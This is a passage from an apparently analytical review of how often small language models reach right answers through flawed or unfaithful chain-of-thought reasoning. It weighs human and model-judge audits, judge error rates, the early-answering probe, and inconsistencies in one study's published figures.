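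All these percentages come from single solutions or from solutions that a scoring model selected. They show that solutions which reach the right answer by luck are common on hard problems, but not how such solutions affect the result of a vote.

### Checking the steps as the number of chains grows

Yu Wang and colleagues used two ways of choosing among many complete chains. In best-of-N, a reward model (a model that scores solutions) rates each of N chains and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In weighted voting, each chain's vote counts in proportion to its score:

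â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ v(yᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a)

Here v(yᵢ) is the score of chain i. The 72-billion-parameter reward model could give negative scores, so the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 on each question. The lowest-scoring chain therefore had a weight of zero. They chose weighted voting over plain voting because it had been more accurate in earlier work. Annotators read only the highest-scoring chain that reached the winning answer.

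This limits what the study can show about plain voting, which ignores the steps. A reward model takes the steps into account, so if it gives careful solutions higher scores, the one the annotators read will be sounder than a typical solution with the same answer. The study will then underestimate how often a plain vote is right by luck.

The results for small models are even less direct evidence about voting. For the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models, the researchers sampled complete chains of reasoning on 90 AIME problems. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they used 100 MATH problems and tree search, in which a reward model guides the solution as the model writes it. They then took a weighted vote only on the Qwen model's answers, so this is the closest the study comes to voting in a small model.

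In all these experiments, accuracy generally rose with N, both before and after the researchers removed the flawed solutions. More sampling therefore produced more sound solutions as well as more right answers, which is evidence that the gains are not just luck. But a gap between the two accuracies remained throughout, and Yu Wang and colleagues conclude that more sampling does not effectively reduce the problem of right answers reached through flawed reasoning.

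However, we cannot tell from a persistent gap alone whether the added right answers were as flawed as the earlier ones. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, or from 32% to 52% when right answers with flawed solutions are not counted. The gap is 8 points both times, but the flawed share of right answers falls from 20% to 13%. For that share to stay at 20%, the gap would have to widen to 12 points.

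The paper reports results for two 1.5-billion-parameter models on the AIME with best-of-256. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct got 27.8% of the problems right, but 16.0% of those solutions (4 of 25) were flawed. A version called Oat-Zero, trained with rewards for final answers alone, got 30.0% right, with 25.9% (7 of 27) flawed. Excluding the flawed solutions reverses the ranking, with 21 sound answers for the first model and 20 for the second. The researchers suggest that rewarding only final answers may have raised the flawed share, but the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 25 runs from about 6% to 35%. Even the upper end is below the 50 to 69% that Advani reported for somewhat larger models on other tasks. This conflict depends partly on who or what judges the steps.

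Some newer models write a long stretch of reasoning before a separate, shorter solution. Yu Wang and colleagues tested one with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, using a weighted vote over 64 chains. Of 69 correct AIME answers, two had errors in the final solution, although the reasoning before it was right. Annotators judged only the final solutions, and many of these left out details needed to check them, so 2 in 69 is better treated as a minimum.

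### Why pass@N suffers more

Yu Wang and colleagues also compared pass@N with best-of-N for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the AIME. Pass@N was far higher when they checked only final answers. The gap was much smaller when they excluded flawed solutions, which means that many of the extra questions counted as solved under pass@N had only lucky solutions.

Pass@N counts a question as solved even if only one chain in 256 reaches the right answer by luck, but that one chain would almost never win a plain vote. The inflation of pass@N therefore doesn't measure how much luck inflates the voting gain. It does suggest that, within a single test, right answers are less likely to come from sound reasoning on questions the model rarely answers correctly.

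### The questions that voting adds

Most of the voting gain comes from questions that a single chain often gets wrong but where the right answer is still the most common one. If right answers are more often lucky on questions that are harder for the model, the right answers that voting adds should be lucky more often than those the model already gave reliably.

The overall rate can conceal this. Here is an invented test of 300 questions:

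| Questions | Lucky share of right chains | Right with one chain | Right after many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 5% | 95 | 100 |
| 100 middling | 30% | 50 | 100 |
| 100 hard | 60% | 10 | 0 |

Lucky answers make up 16.6% of the right answers with one chain and 17.5% after voting. Among the 55 right answers gained on easy and medium questions, the share is 28%. The overall share barely changes because voting also loses the ten right answers on hard questions, and most of those were lucky.

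None of the three studies separates the questions gained by voting from the rest, so this remains an inference from differences between tests and from the pass@N result. To measure it directly, annotators would have to read every chain that reached the winning answer on questions where a small model's vote is right but its single chains usually fail.

On some questions, a model gets the right answer only by luck. Mang and colleagues found 32 questions that their 4-billion-parameter model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only with flawed solutions. They then tested larger models on these questions, and those models also gave some flawed solutions. If a vote over the smaller model's attempts picked the right answer, it would be by luck. But a question needed only one right answer to be included, and one right answer in 32 attempts would rarely win a vote.

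A lucky answer's chance of winning such a vote depends on how often the model repeats it. Mang and colleagues had the 4-billion-parameter model answer without writing any steps and kept its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the test, these included the right answer for 33 to 73% of the problems. They included it for 83% of the problems whose solutions had "miracle steps", where the right result appears abruptly after invalid work, and for 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The researchers think the model may remember some answers from its training, which would make the same lucky answer come up repeatedly. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Also, an answer can be among the 64 most probable and still be far from the most common.

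The hand-checked rates also put a rough limit on how much of the gain luck could explain. Suppose a small model goes from 50 to 57 right answers in 100 on GSM8K, and 3.5% of the 57 are lucky. That is two answers, so even if voting had added both, they would make up less than a third of the seven gained. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Instruct model on the AIME, the four flawed answers could be most of the gain only if sampling had added fewer than eight. These limits assume that the solutions people read are representative of the chains behind a plain vote, which is doubtful for the AIME because of the reward model. On Omni-MATH, about half of the right answers were flawed, so luck could account for all of a typical voting gain.

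## Audits of small models by other models

Reading chains by hand is slow, so some researchers have other models do it. Advani collected 10,734 chains from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three tests: GSM8K, the multiple-choice science questions of ARC, and HotpotQA, whose questions call for facts from more than one text. Three larger language models then marked the steps. By their marks, the following shares of correct answers had flawed reasoning behind them:

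| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The 50 to 69% range that the paper emphasises comes from the last row. About a quarter of the chains came from a plain prompt. For the rest, the model either received helpful background text (on GSM8K, a breakdown of the correct solution) or had to criticise or verify its own work. The paper does not state whether the table covers only the plain prompt, or how many correct answers each percentage is based on.

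According to the study's main text, the models used greedy decoding, so each gave one answer per question under each prompt, though the appendix gives a temperature of typically 0.7 to 1.0. The study measures how often small models reach correct answers through bad reasoning. It did not use voting, so it provides no evidence on whether voting makes this more or less common.

The results would also be surprising if the flags mostly marked lucky answers. A guess is far more likely to be right on ARC, which is multiple-choice, than on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, yet the average flagged share is slightly lower on ARC (51.4%) than on GSM8K (55.4%).

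### What the score counts as flawed

The judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A chain's score is the average of its marks, and Advani called a chain flawed if the score was below 0.8. A chain of n steps therefore fails when it loses more than n/5 marks, so the verdict depends on length as well as on errors:

| Chain | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
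| Two steps, one partly flawed | 0.75 | Flawed |
| Four steps, one wrong | 0.75 | Flawed |
| Five steps, one wrong | 0.80 | Passes |
| Ten steps, two wrong | 0.80 | Passes |

A short reasoning chain can fail an audit over a slip in wording, while a five-step chain can pass despite the one error that means its correct answer was luck.

In the paper's example, 15% of 80 is worked out as 80 × 0.2 = 12, with two errors in separate steps that cancel out. A judge that marks both steps wrong gives the chain 0, and one that marks only the multiplier wrong gives it 0.5, so the chain fails either way. But if the same two steps followed eight valid ones, the chain would score 0.80 even with both marked wrong, and it would pass with an equally lucky answer. The answer in the paper's example may not have been lucky, though, since a model could have multiplied by 0.15, which does give 12, and written the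 multiplier down rounded to 0.2.

Advani suggests that Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest rate because it writes longer chains, which have more room for error. But because the score is an average over steps, extra steps also dilute each error. Longer chains tend to fall below 0.8 only if the judges deduct more than about a fifth of the marks on a typical step. If they deduct less, longer chains tend to pass more often.

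Advani chose 0.8 after trying thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, as the best balance between catching flawed chains and avoiding false alarms. Finding that balance requires a set of chains already known to be flawed or sound, and the paper does not describe one. What it offers as validation is agreement among the judges on 500 steps, measured by Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

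The result was 0.657, which is fairly high. But it measures the judges' agreement with one another, not with people, so it would be just as high if they shared a mistaken standard. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often model judges err together. The average correlation between the errors of ten judges was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three judges with that correlation are worth about two independent ones, according to the formula used earlier for votes.

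Advani also trained a small neural network to predict which chains the judges would fail, and it reached an F1 of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of flawed chains caught). The network's inputs were a numerical summary of the text's meaning and seven measures such as length and number of steps. Such a summary is unlikely to capture an arithmetic error like 80 × 0.2 = 12. The network may have succeeded because the judges' verdicts follow topic, wording and length. It may also have learned which questions tend to produce failed chains, since chains on the same question could appear in both its training and test data.

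### How reliable model judges are

Yu Wang and colleagues tested model judges on 453 solutions that people had labelled. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o whether each solution was sound, and told them to disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer. The human annotators were allowed to do much the same. The researchers considered even GPT-4o's F1 score unsatisfactory and relied on people for their main results.

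F1 combines two kinds of mistake that matter differently here. False alarms make lucky answers look more common than they are, and missed errors make them look rarer. Zheng and colleagues reported the two separately for judges from 2024. They asked each judge to name the first wrong step, or to say that there was none:

| Judge | Sound GSM8K solutions rejected | First error located, GSM8K | Sound Omni-MATH solutions rejected | First error located, Omni-MATH |
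|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2.1% | 88.9% | 8.3% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 70.0% | 34.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8% | 40.6% | 71.4% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.8% | 44.4% | 99.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0% | 15.5% | 12.0% | 6.9% |

The small judges were of little use. Llama-3.1-8B rejected nearly every solution, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost none. The figures for all three judges come from a majority vote over eight verdicts, which seems to have made Qwen2.5-7B's results worse. With a single greedy verdict, it rejected 33.7% of the sound GSM8K solutions, half as many as with the vote. Sampling could account for some of the difference, but voting should also amplify a judge's tendency to reject solutions, just as it reinforces any wrong answer that a model often repeats.

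Even the better figures probably overstate how well the judges catch lucky chains. Of the 207 flawed GSM8K solutions in that test, 200 had a wrong final answer. A strong judge can solve a grade-school problem itself, see that its answer differs from the solution's, and look for the mistake. With a lucky chain the two answers match, so the judge has no such sign that the reasoning is flawed.

In an older test, *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4-Turbo made both kinds of mistake. It rejected a correct solution containing the equation 112 − 3x = 85 on the grounds that the equation should have been 3x = 112 − 85, which is equivalent. It accepted a solution that calculated 11/8 of 72 as 90 instead of 99. Overall, it rejected 30.5% of sound solutions and accepted 8.2% of flawed ones.

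The prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. When Zeng and colleagues added three marked examples to the prompt, two of them correct solutions, the share of sound solutions that Claude 3 Sonnet rejected fell from 64.9% to 11.6%, while the share of flawed solutions it accepted rose from 10.2% to 55.2%. Adding the examples would therefore have changed an audit's verdict on a small model's reasoning from very poor to fairly good.

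Newer judges are better, though the good results come with conditions. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced one general judge with five specialised ones, four of which each looked for a particular kind of faulty step. Together they reached an F1 of 0.93 against human labels, on one type of problem and on the development set. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much harder material, 1,860 steps from olympiad solutions by leading models of the time. It scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on valid steps and their accuracy on invalid ones, so random guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 reached 86.5%, GPT-4.1 56.2% and Qwen2.5-7B 48.8%.

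Pandit and colleagues attribute the low scores to the weaker judges' habit of marking nearly every step correct. The strength of that habit can be calculated from their figures, because they also give the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies. For GPT-4.1, the two means imply that it accepted 98% of the valid steps and caught 14% of the invalid ones.

Weak judges can therefore err in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-7B rejected most of the sound grade-school solutions but was among the judges that missed errors in olympiad solutions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested judges on final answers rather than steps. Its three best small judges, of which only Qwen3-8B has fewer than 10 billion parameters, made 60 to 65% of their mistakes by accepting wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one cause of such leniency. A judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the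 same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own family. This is less of a worry for Advani's judges, none of which shares a developer with the models it marked.

Strong judges still disagree about what counts as a fault. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) had three judges check the same 300 solutions to advanced science problems for shortcuts. Gemini flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. These shortcuts include valid methods that avoid the analysis a problem is meant to test, such as finding a root numerically, so many of the flagged solutions would not be lucky in the sense used here. The same paper also ran an ordinary step checker on 117 correct solutions without shortcuts, and it flagged 53.0% of them for local slips. Some of those slips may be real, but a checker that counts them all will mark about half of such solutions as flawed.

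### How false alarms distort a low rate

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of sound chains and catches 80% of flawed ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the share of chains it will flag:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true flawed share, q₁ is the share of flawed chains the judge catches, and q₀ is the share of sound chains it accepts. On GSM8K, people found flaws in 3.5% of right answers. The judge would flag 0.8 × 3.5% = 2.8% of right answers correctly and 0.1 × 96.5% = 9.65% wrongly, for a total of about 12.5%. The same judge does much less harm on harder tests:

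| True flawed share | Share flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (GSM8K) | 12.5% | 22% |
| 18.8% (MATH) | 23.2% | 65% |
| 51.8% (Omni-MATH) | 46.3% | 90% |

On GSM8K, the judge's estimate is more than three times the true rate, and nearly four in five of its flags are false. On Omni-MATH, it slightly underestimates the rate. Model audits are therefore least trustworthy on easy problems, where small models get most of their right answers. The same distortion affects any score that accepts an answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning.

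The formula can be turned round to recover the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ on a calibration set of examples labelled by people, then computing

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.1245 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 3.5%. But low rates are still hard to estimate precisely. If people label 200 sound chains, the estimate of q₀ has a standard error of about two points. An estimate two points too low would give 0.7% instead of 3.5%, and one two points too high would give 6.2%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge is right on 60% of both sound and flawed chains, the denominator is 0.2, so each point of error in the flagged share moves the result by five points.

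Marking by steps also distorts the results, because a chain's chance of being wrongly failed depends on how many steps it has. Suppose the judge wrongly gives 0 to one valid step in ten, independently, and the 0.8 threshold applies. A fully valid four-step chain fails if the judge makes a single error, which happens 34% of the time. A five-step chain fails only if the judge makes at least two, which happens 8% of the time.

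### Why one study found 55% and another 3.5%

Advani found that an average of 55.4% of right answers on GSM8K were lucky, while Zheng and colleagues' annotators found 3.5%. These rates lead to different conclusions about the earlier example of a small model that rises from 50 to 57 right answers in 100. At 3.5%, there would be too few lucky answers to account for most of the gain, but at 55.4%, about 32 of the 57 would be lucky, and luck could account for all of it.

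Chance does not explain the gap. The human figure comes from 7 flawed solutions out of 200, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 7%.

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference either, because both studies include Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Zheng and colleagues don't say which models wrote the seven flawed solutions, but their counts limit how high each model's rate could be. They had 13 error-free GSM8K solutions from Llama-3-8B and 15 from Qwen2.5-7B. If Llama-3-8B had written all seven flawed ones, its rate would be 7 in 20, or 35%. If Qwen2.5-7B had written them all, its rate would be 7 in 22, or 32%. The judges' figures were 59.2% for Llama-3-8B and 62.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

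The solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded cannot close the gap either. They discarded 30% of solutions over all four tests. Even if they discarded the same share of right answers on GSM8K, and all of those had flawed reasoning, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning would rise only to 32%.

Zeng and colleagues' data allow a rough second check with human readers. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer GSM8K questions and variants of them at a temperature of 1, aiming for about half the answers to be right. Annotators found 1,428 of the 2,999 solutions (47.6%) fully sound. If exactly half the answers were right, about 5% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. If 55% were right, about 13% did. At Advani's rate, only about 670 solutions would have been sound if half the answers were right. The annotators did not count redundant steps as errors, so their standard was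 milder than some, but they read every chain that ended in the right answer.

Sampling is harder to compare because Advani's main text and appendix contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If Advani's chains were greedy, they should if anything have contained fewer random slips. If they were not, the two settings were similar.

The threshold probably lowers the rate of flawed solutions, while the half marks raise it. Zheng and colleagues counted a solution as flawed if it had even one wrong step, but the 0.8 threshold lets a single wrong step pass in any chain of five or more. Half marks can offset this only if there are many of them, since a chain of five steps, about the average for GSM8K in the human study, needs three partly flawed steps to fail. The net effect is unknown because Advani does not report chain lengths for GSM8K. However, the threshold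 alone cannot turn a low rate into a high one, so the judges must have taken marks off a great many steps.

The remaining possible explanations are the judges and what they had to decide. If the true rate was 3.5%, the judges would have had to reject about 54% of sound chains to reach 55.4%. GPT-4o rejected 8.8% in the human-labelled test. That would have given a rate of around 11%, so the false alarms of a decent judge with a sensible prompt don't explain the difference.

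The prompt may have led the judges to reject valid steps. The main text describes GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash marking steps on the three-point scale, but the appendix names DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and prints a yes-or-no prompt on whether a step is "fully and correctly supported" by a context. The prompt has a place for the context and the step, but not for earlier steps. In the penguin problem, a judge could see "24 − 12 = 12" without the line that established the 24. A step that relies on a dozen being twelve could fail because the context does not say so. A true fact that the model remembered could fail in the same way on HotpotQA, which has the highest flagged share. Several judges given this prompt would also agree with one another, because they would make the same mistakes. With yes-or-no marks, rejecting one valid step in three would be enough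 to explain the GSM8K figure for five-step chains, and rejecting fewer than one in five would be enough for four-step chains.

Advani reports hand-sorting 1,000 steps that had been flagged as flawed. On the plain prompt, almost all of them were calculation errors, fabrications or logical leaps. If a careful reader found so few doubtful cases, that would be good evidence that the flags were correct. However, the paper's appendix includes a prompt for a model to do a similar sorting. That prompt states at the start that the step is flawed, and it has no category for steps that turn out to be valid.

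The hand-checked figure is the better estimate for GSM8K, because people read the solutions against a reference and at least three of them had to agree. People could test the judges' figure with little work by reading 30 of the flagged GSM8K chains. If the hand-checked figure of 3.5% is about right, at most one in sixteen of the flagged answers has a real flaw, so they would find about two flawed chains, compared with close to 30 if the judges are right.

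## Probes of whether the written reasoning produced the answer

People and model judges can assess whether the steps of a chain are valid, but not whether those steps produced the answer. Researchers test this by removing or altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. If the steps did not produce the answer, agreement between chains is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all of these studies test single chains, so their results bear on how models reach right answers and only indirectly on the voting gain.

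### Taking the chain away

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the early-answering probe in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tests, and sampled 100 chains for each question. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each sentence, and prompted the model for an answer at each cut. If the model gives the same answer from the question alone as it does after the full chain, it may have written its reasoning to fit a conclusion it had already reached.

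The score for each test is roughly the share of cut chains that lead to a different answer from the complete chain, averaged over the cuts. A higher score means the answers depended more on the chain.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
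| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

A simpler version uses only the earliest cut. It scores a chain 1 if its answer differs from the direct answer, which the model gives with no chain, and 0 if the two are the same. The faithfulness score is the average over all chains. The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* instead replaces the chain with three dots, and it also counts an unchanged answer as unfaithful.

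Lanham and colleagues also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. They changed the 24% in the model's chain to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The paper describes this as picking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer. Either way, the model had clearly used the altered step.

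Two further experiments suggest that a chain's content matters more than its length or wording. Replacing chains with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computing time alone does not explain why chains help. When another model reworded the chains, accuracy stayed about the same on almost every test.

### Reliance is not validity

The early-answering probe shows whether the answer changes when the chain is missing. It does not show whether the steps are right, as four possible chains for the penguin problem make clear:

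| Chain ending in 12 | Direct answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 12 | Unfaithful |
| Sound | 16 | Faithful |
| Lucky | 12 | Unfaithful |
| Lucky | 16 | Faithful |

The test considers only whether the model would give the same answer without the chain. A correct derivation therefore counts as unfaithful if the model already knew the answer, and a chain that reaches 12 through two cancelling errors counts as faithful if the model would otherwise have answered differently. ARC Easy probably contains many correct derivations that the test counts as unfaithful, since the model got 96% of the questions right with or without a chain.

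LogiQA shows the opposite problem, because the model relied on its reasoning but gained little from it. The chains changed many answers, yet accuracy rose by only one point, so they must have made nearly as many right answers wrong as they corrected.

The probe can mislead even as a test of reliance. A model that can reach 12 directly may still work through the steps when it writes them out, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can also add up seven eights. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, and that they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers.

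Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied the simple version to three families of open models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Many of the smallest models looked very unfaithful because they favoured a particular letter, and a model that always picks A gives the same answer with or without a chain. In the study's version of TruthfulQA, one of its tests, A was the correct option on every question, so always picking A would have scored 100%.

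Bentham and colleagues corrected for the models' habit of favoring certain answer letters. They shuffled the options, measured how often the model kept the same letter when answering directly, and divided the share of unchanged answers by that rate. Afterward, the smallest models looked much less unfaithful, and unfaithfulness rose with accuracy much more consistently (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025). They concluded that researchers should be wary of using the probe to measure faithfulness.

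The caution is reasonable, but the correction itself creates part of that link. If a model always finds the right option among four, it gives the same letter after a random shuffle only a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its unfaithfulness score by four. A model that always picks A keeps its letter every time, so its score does not change. The correction may also discount real unfaithfulness. If a model picks A whatever it has written, its chain did not produce the answer, and the original verdict was right. This letter habit is a shortcut in the sense used here, and the uncorrected probe can detect it.

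### Four large models and up to 20 chains

A single-author study from January 2026 directly tested whether voting makes reasoning more faithful, using four large models and 100 GSM8K problems, with one, five and 20 chains per problem. To get the direct answer, the study prompted the models for the number alone at a temperature of zero. The table gives accuracy and the faithfulness score for each number of chains.

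| Model | Accuracy, N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 | Score, N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

The author noted that GPT-5.2 became more accurate but no more faithful, and suggested that voting may partly amplify "confident-but-unfaithful reasoning". If so, the model often favors the correct answer before it writes anything, and its chains converge on that answer. The author thought that Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, moved away from initially correct answers when it had to reason several times.

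With one chain, DeepSeek got 98 problems right, and its chain agreed with its direct answer on 56. At most two of those shared answers can be wrong, and a direct answer that differs from the chain's can be right only where the chain is wrong, so the direct answers were right on between 54 and 58 problems. For a model this accurate, a faithfulness score of 0.44 mostly reflects that it fails about 44% of the problems when it cannot write out its working.

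### Why the Claude figures cannot be right

The study's most striking result is the jump in Claude's score from 0.270 to 0.891. If the score is an average over chains, no such jump should occur. Write sᵢ for the score of chain i, which is 1 if its answer differs from the direct answer and 0 otherwise. The program draws every chain in the same way, so for any N

E[(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N] = E[s₁]

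More chains make the average less noisy but do not change its expected value, for the same reason that the expected share of a question's supporters that are sound stays constant. Chance cannot explain the jump of 0.62 either, because with 100 problems the standard error of the difference between two such averages is at most about 0.07.

The score could depend on N if it compared the direct answer with the voted answer instead, but the accuracy figures don't fit that reading. On that reading, a score of 0.270 means that Claude's single chain agreed with the direct answer on 73 problems, and a score of 0.891 means that the vote over five chains agreed with it on about 11. If the direct answers stayed the same, the vote and the single chain must have differed on at least 62 problems. However, the single chain was right on 78 problems and the vote on about 74, so they gave the same correct answer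 on at least 52 and can have differed on at most 48.

The accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, since each problem is worth a whole percentage point. Among smaller samples, only 35, 70 or 74 problems allow a share that rounds to 74.3%, which suggests that at least 26 results are missing. But the confidence interval for N = 5 runs from 65.0% to 83.0%, whole percentages that 100 problems would produce. A separate count of the problems that Claude gained and lost at N = 20 also covers all 100 and gives 74 right answers. The estimate and its supporting figures do not seem to come from the same data.

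The intervals for the faithfulness scores are too narrow. For 27 changed answers out of 100, a 95% interval should run from about 0.18 to 0.36. The study gives 0.23 to 0.31, which is less than half as wide. An interval that narrow would require about 470 independent comparisons. This error makes small changes look more certain than they are. The study reports DeepSeek's rise from 0.440 to 0.541 as statistically significant, but judged by intervals of the proper width, it could easily be noise.

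The jump may have occurred because the program counted failed or empty responses as changed answers. If the true score was 0.27 throughout, failures in 85% of the comparisons at N = 5 and 54% at N = 20 would produce the published figures. This is a guess, but someone with the raw responses could check it quickly. The 78% accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with one chain also looks suspiciously low, since it is only slightly above what PaLM reached by voting in 2022, and DeepSeek got 98% on the same kind of problem. The 1,024-token limit may have cut off some chains, or the program may have misread some answers.

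The scores of the three models other than Claude are consistent with no change. The equation predicts this whether or not voting selects answers the models had already reached. The voting gains are also uncertain. Only one of the eight comparisons with a single chain, GPT-5.2's rise to 90%, had a p-value below 0.05. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result about a third of the time even if voting had no effect.

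GPT-5.2's figures, taken at face value, allow a rough test of the idea that voting amplifies the model's hunches (its direct answers). Its single chain agreed with the direct answer on 46 problems and was wrong on 22, so the direct answers were right on at most 46 + 22 = 68 problems. The vote over five chains was right on 90, so at least 22 of its right answers differed from the direct answer. Amplified hunches therefore can't explain all of the vote's accuracy, but they could still explain its gain over a single chain, because the problems that voting added could all be ones where the direct answer was right and the single chain was wrong.

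The study could settle this only by reporting the direct answers on the problems that were solved only with voting. The same experiment would be more useful on a small model, since the study tested none.

### Faithfulness as people judge it

*FaithCoT-Bench* tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two commercial models on questions in logic, general facts, algebra and biomedicine. Two annotators read each reasoning chain and its answer, judged whether the chain seemed faithful, and discarded the cases on which they could not agree.

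| Final answer | Judged faithful | Judged unfaithful | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The annotators considered the chain unfaithful for almost a quarter of the right answers. Faithfulness and correctness often diverge, as the paper emphasises, but its counts also show a clear link between them. The answer was right for 76% of the faithful chains and 48% of the unfaithful ones.

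The annotators could not see how the models reached their answers, so they relied on signs in the text. The most common sign was a skipped step, followed by an explanation that focused on the chosen option and neglected the others. Skipped steps were also among the flaws that led Yu Wang's annotators to call a right answer lucky. The 23% therefore includes both chains that did not produce the answer and chains with faulty steps. Across all the unfaithful chains, 58% had gaps or breaks in the reasoning and 42% seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. If the same split held among the right answers, which the paper does not establish, about 14% of them would have broken reasoning.

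Some of the labels are debatable. One TruthfulQA question asks what the word "coma" originally stood for, and the correct answer is that it did not stand for anything. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, that it kept this meaning in English, and that it therefore did not stand for any phrase. The annotators marked this as unfaithful on the grounds that the model had overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. Another reader could easily find the reasoning consistent and its conclusion correct.

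*FaithCoT-Bench* also tested how well early answering identifies the chains that people called unfaithful. The table compares its F1 with that of random labels for the two small models:

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B, early answering | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Qwen2.5-7B, early answering | Qwen2.5-7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 48.6 | 35.4 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| General facts | 52.6 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 34.8 |
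| Algebra | 53.3 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 40.7 |
| Biomedicine | 48.3 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 46.8 |

Early answering beat random labels by an average of 11 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but was no better on average for Qwen2.5-7B. The probe measures what happens when the chain is missing, while the annotators judged how the chain reads. Neither method observes the process that produced the answer, so these results don't show whether the probe or the annotators' judgments are at fault.

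Model judges agreed with the annotators much more often, with an F1 of 65 to 79 for the best judge on these two models' chains. But the judges read the same text as the annotators, and their instructions described much the same signs that the annotators looked for. Their agreement shows that a model can apply the annotators' criteria, but it doesn't show whether those criteria identify unfaithful reasoning.

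### Uncertain answers and narrow votes

A more recent method measures how far an answer depends on steps that should not matter to it. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested five models, four of them small: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Ministral models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. (This is Chenruo Liu's group, not the Liu who analysed how accuracy changes as votes are added.) The method works as follows:

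1. A large language model reads the chain and identifies the earlier steps that the final answer logically needs.
2. The researchers record the small model's probabilities for the answer when it sees the whole chain, when it sees only the needed steps, and when it sees no steps.
3. They measure the gaps between these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖r) = Σ p log(p/r), which is zero when p and r are the same.

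The unfaithfulness of the answer is then

U = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

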